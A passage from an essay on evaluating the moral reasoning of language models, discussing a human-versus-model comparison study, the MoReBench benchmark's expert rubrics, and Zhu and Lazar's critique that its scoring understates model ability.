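Claude's score of −0.35, in log-odds, means that its answer would beat the human one in 41% of comparisons, and GPT-4o's +0.33 in the first experiment means 58%. These differences are modest, and the human answers had an advantage because Kilov and colleagues picked the best of several human answers to each story but used each model's first. They did this in both experiments, so it doesn't explain the reversal. Different stories and different raters might explain it, and giving the same stories in a tidy and a cluttered version would remove that doubt.

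Professional philosophers did no better than ordinary people in the second experiment. Either their training gives no advantage on everyday cases, or the raters could not recognise the advantage. The models are also old, so the finding is a reason to include cluttered cases in a study, but not an estimate of how current agents would handle them.

### How poor is the reasoning?

The largest attempt to score moral reasoning is *MoReBench* (2025), which contains 1,000 dilemmas. For each one, an expert wrote at least 20 criteria for a good analysis, and a second expert reviewed them. The 53 experts produced 23,018 criteria, weighted from +3 for a critically important point to −3 for a critically harmful one. An LLM judge checks which criteria an analysis meets. For 30 of the dilemmas, two groups of experts wrote strong analyses for opposite conclusions. Their analyses received similar scores,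 so the criteria do not seem to favour one side.

The benchmark's team concluded that frontier models' moral reasoning is lacking, and that neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics and coding predict how well it does. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that the scoring understates the models' ability. Lazar also co-wrote the study with buried facts, so this dispute is not between admirers and critics of the models.

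Their first argument is that the experts wrote checklists while the models wrote essays, and an essay need not include everything its author knows. They also had models write checklists for 100 of the dilemmas and measured how much of the experts' checklists the models' checklists covered.

| Model | Essay score | Checklist coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
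| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 85.7 |

Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models can identify most of the relevant considerations. But when a small, old model scores as well as a frontier one, the test may be too easy. A generic list (who is affected, what the alternatives are, what happens in the long run) would cover some of the criteria for almost any dilemma. Scoring each checklist against the criteria for a different dilemma would show how many.

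The models' lists also contained 2.26 times as many unique points as the experts' lists. Many of the models' unique points concerned the form of the answer, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Models and experts had about the same number of unique points on consequences, harms and benefits (878 and 917).

The other argument is that the experts worded many criteria too specifically. Zhu and Lazar found this problem in 44% of them, although the benchmark's own instructions call for criteria that most good answers would meet. After GPT-5.4 rewrote these criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and every model gained between 16.8 and 20.8 points.

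More general criteria are easier for any answer to meet, including a bad one. For the relief committee, "considers that a broken promise may cost it the hamlet's trust" might become "considers the effects of breaking the promise", which a much vaguer essay would satisfy. After the rewrite, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the benchmark barely distinguished them. The original team also had experts write deliberately weak analyses. Scoring those with the new criteria would show whether the rewrite only stopped good answers from being marked down unfairly or also let bad answers score well.

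Zhu and Lazar have firmer evidence from pairs of criteria, one written by experts and one by models, that make roughly the same point. The same essays met the experts' criteria 81.4% of the time and the models' criteria 89.4% of the time, partly because the experts combined several demands in one criterion. This suggests that the experts' wording lowers the scores, but by less than the rewrite implies.

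Neither side's main figures measure how a person would do. The strong expert analyses, at around 500 words each, averaged 0.53 and 0.55 under the benchmark's formula. If these are on the same scale as the models' scores, most models outscored the experts, which would be strong evidence against reading a score of 70 as poor reasoning. But the models were scored on different cases and may have written longer essays, which have more chances to meet a criterion. Zhu and Lazar concede that they didn't test whether a recommendation follows from the analysis, or whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons.

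*MoReBench* has shown that models leave out much of what experts consider important, and Zhu and Lazar have shown that models can often supply it when asked for a list. So if nobody on the relief committee mentions the hamlet's trust, the researcher should ask each agent to list the relevant considerations before concluding that the agents overlooked it. To find out whether the omission affected the vote, the researcher has to rerun the discussion with an agent that raises the point.
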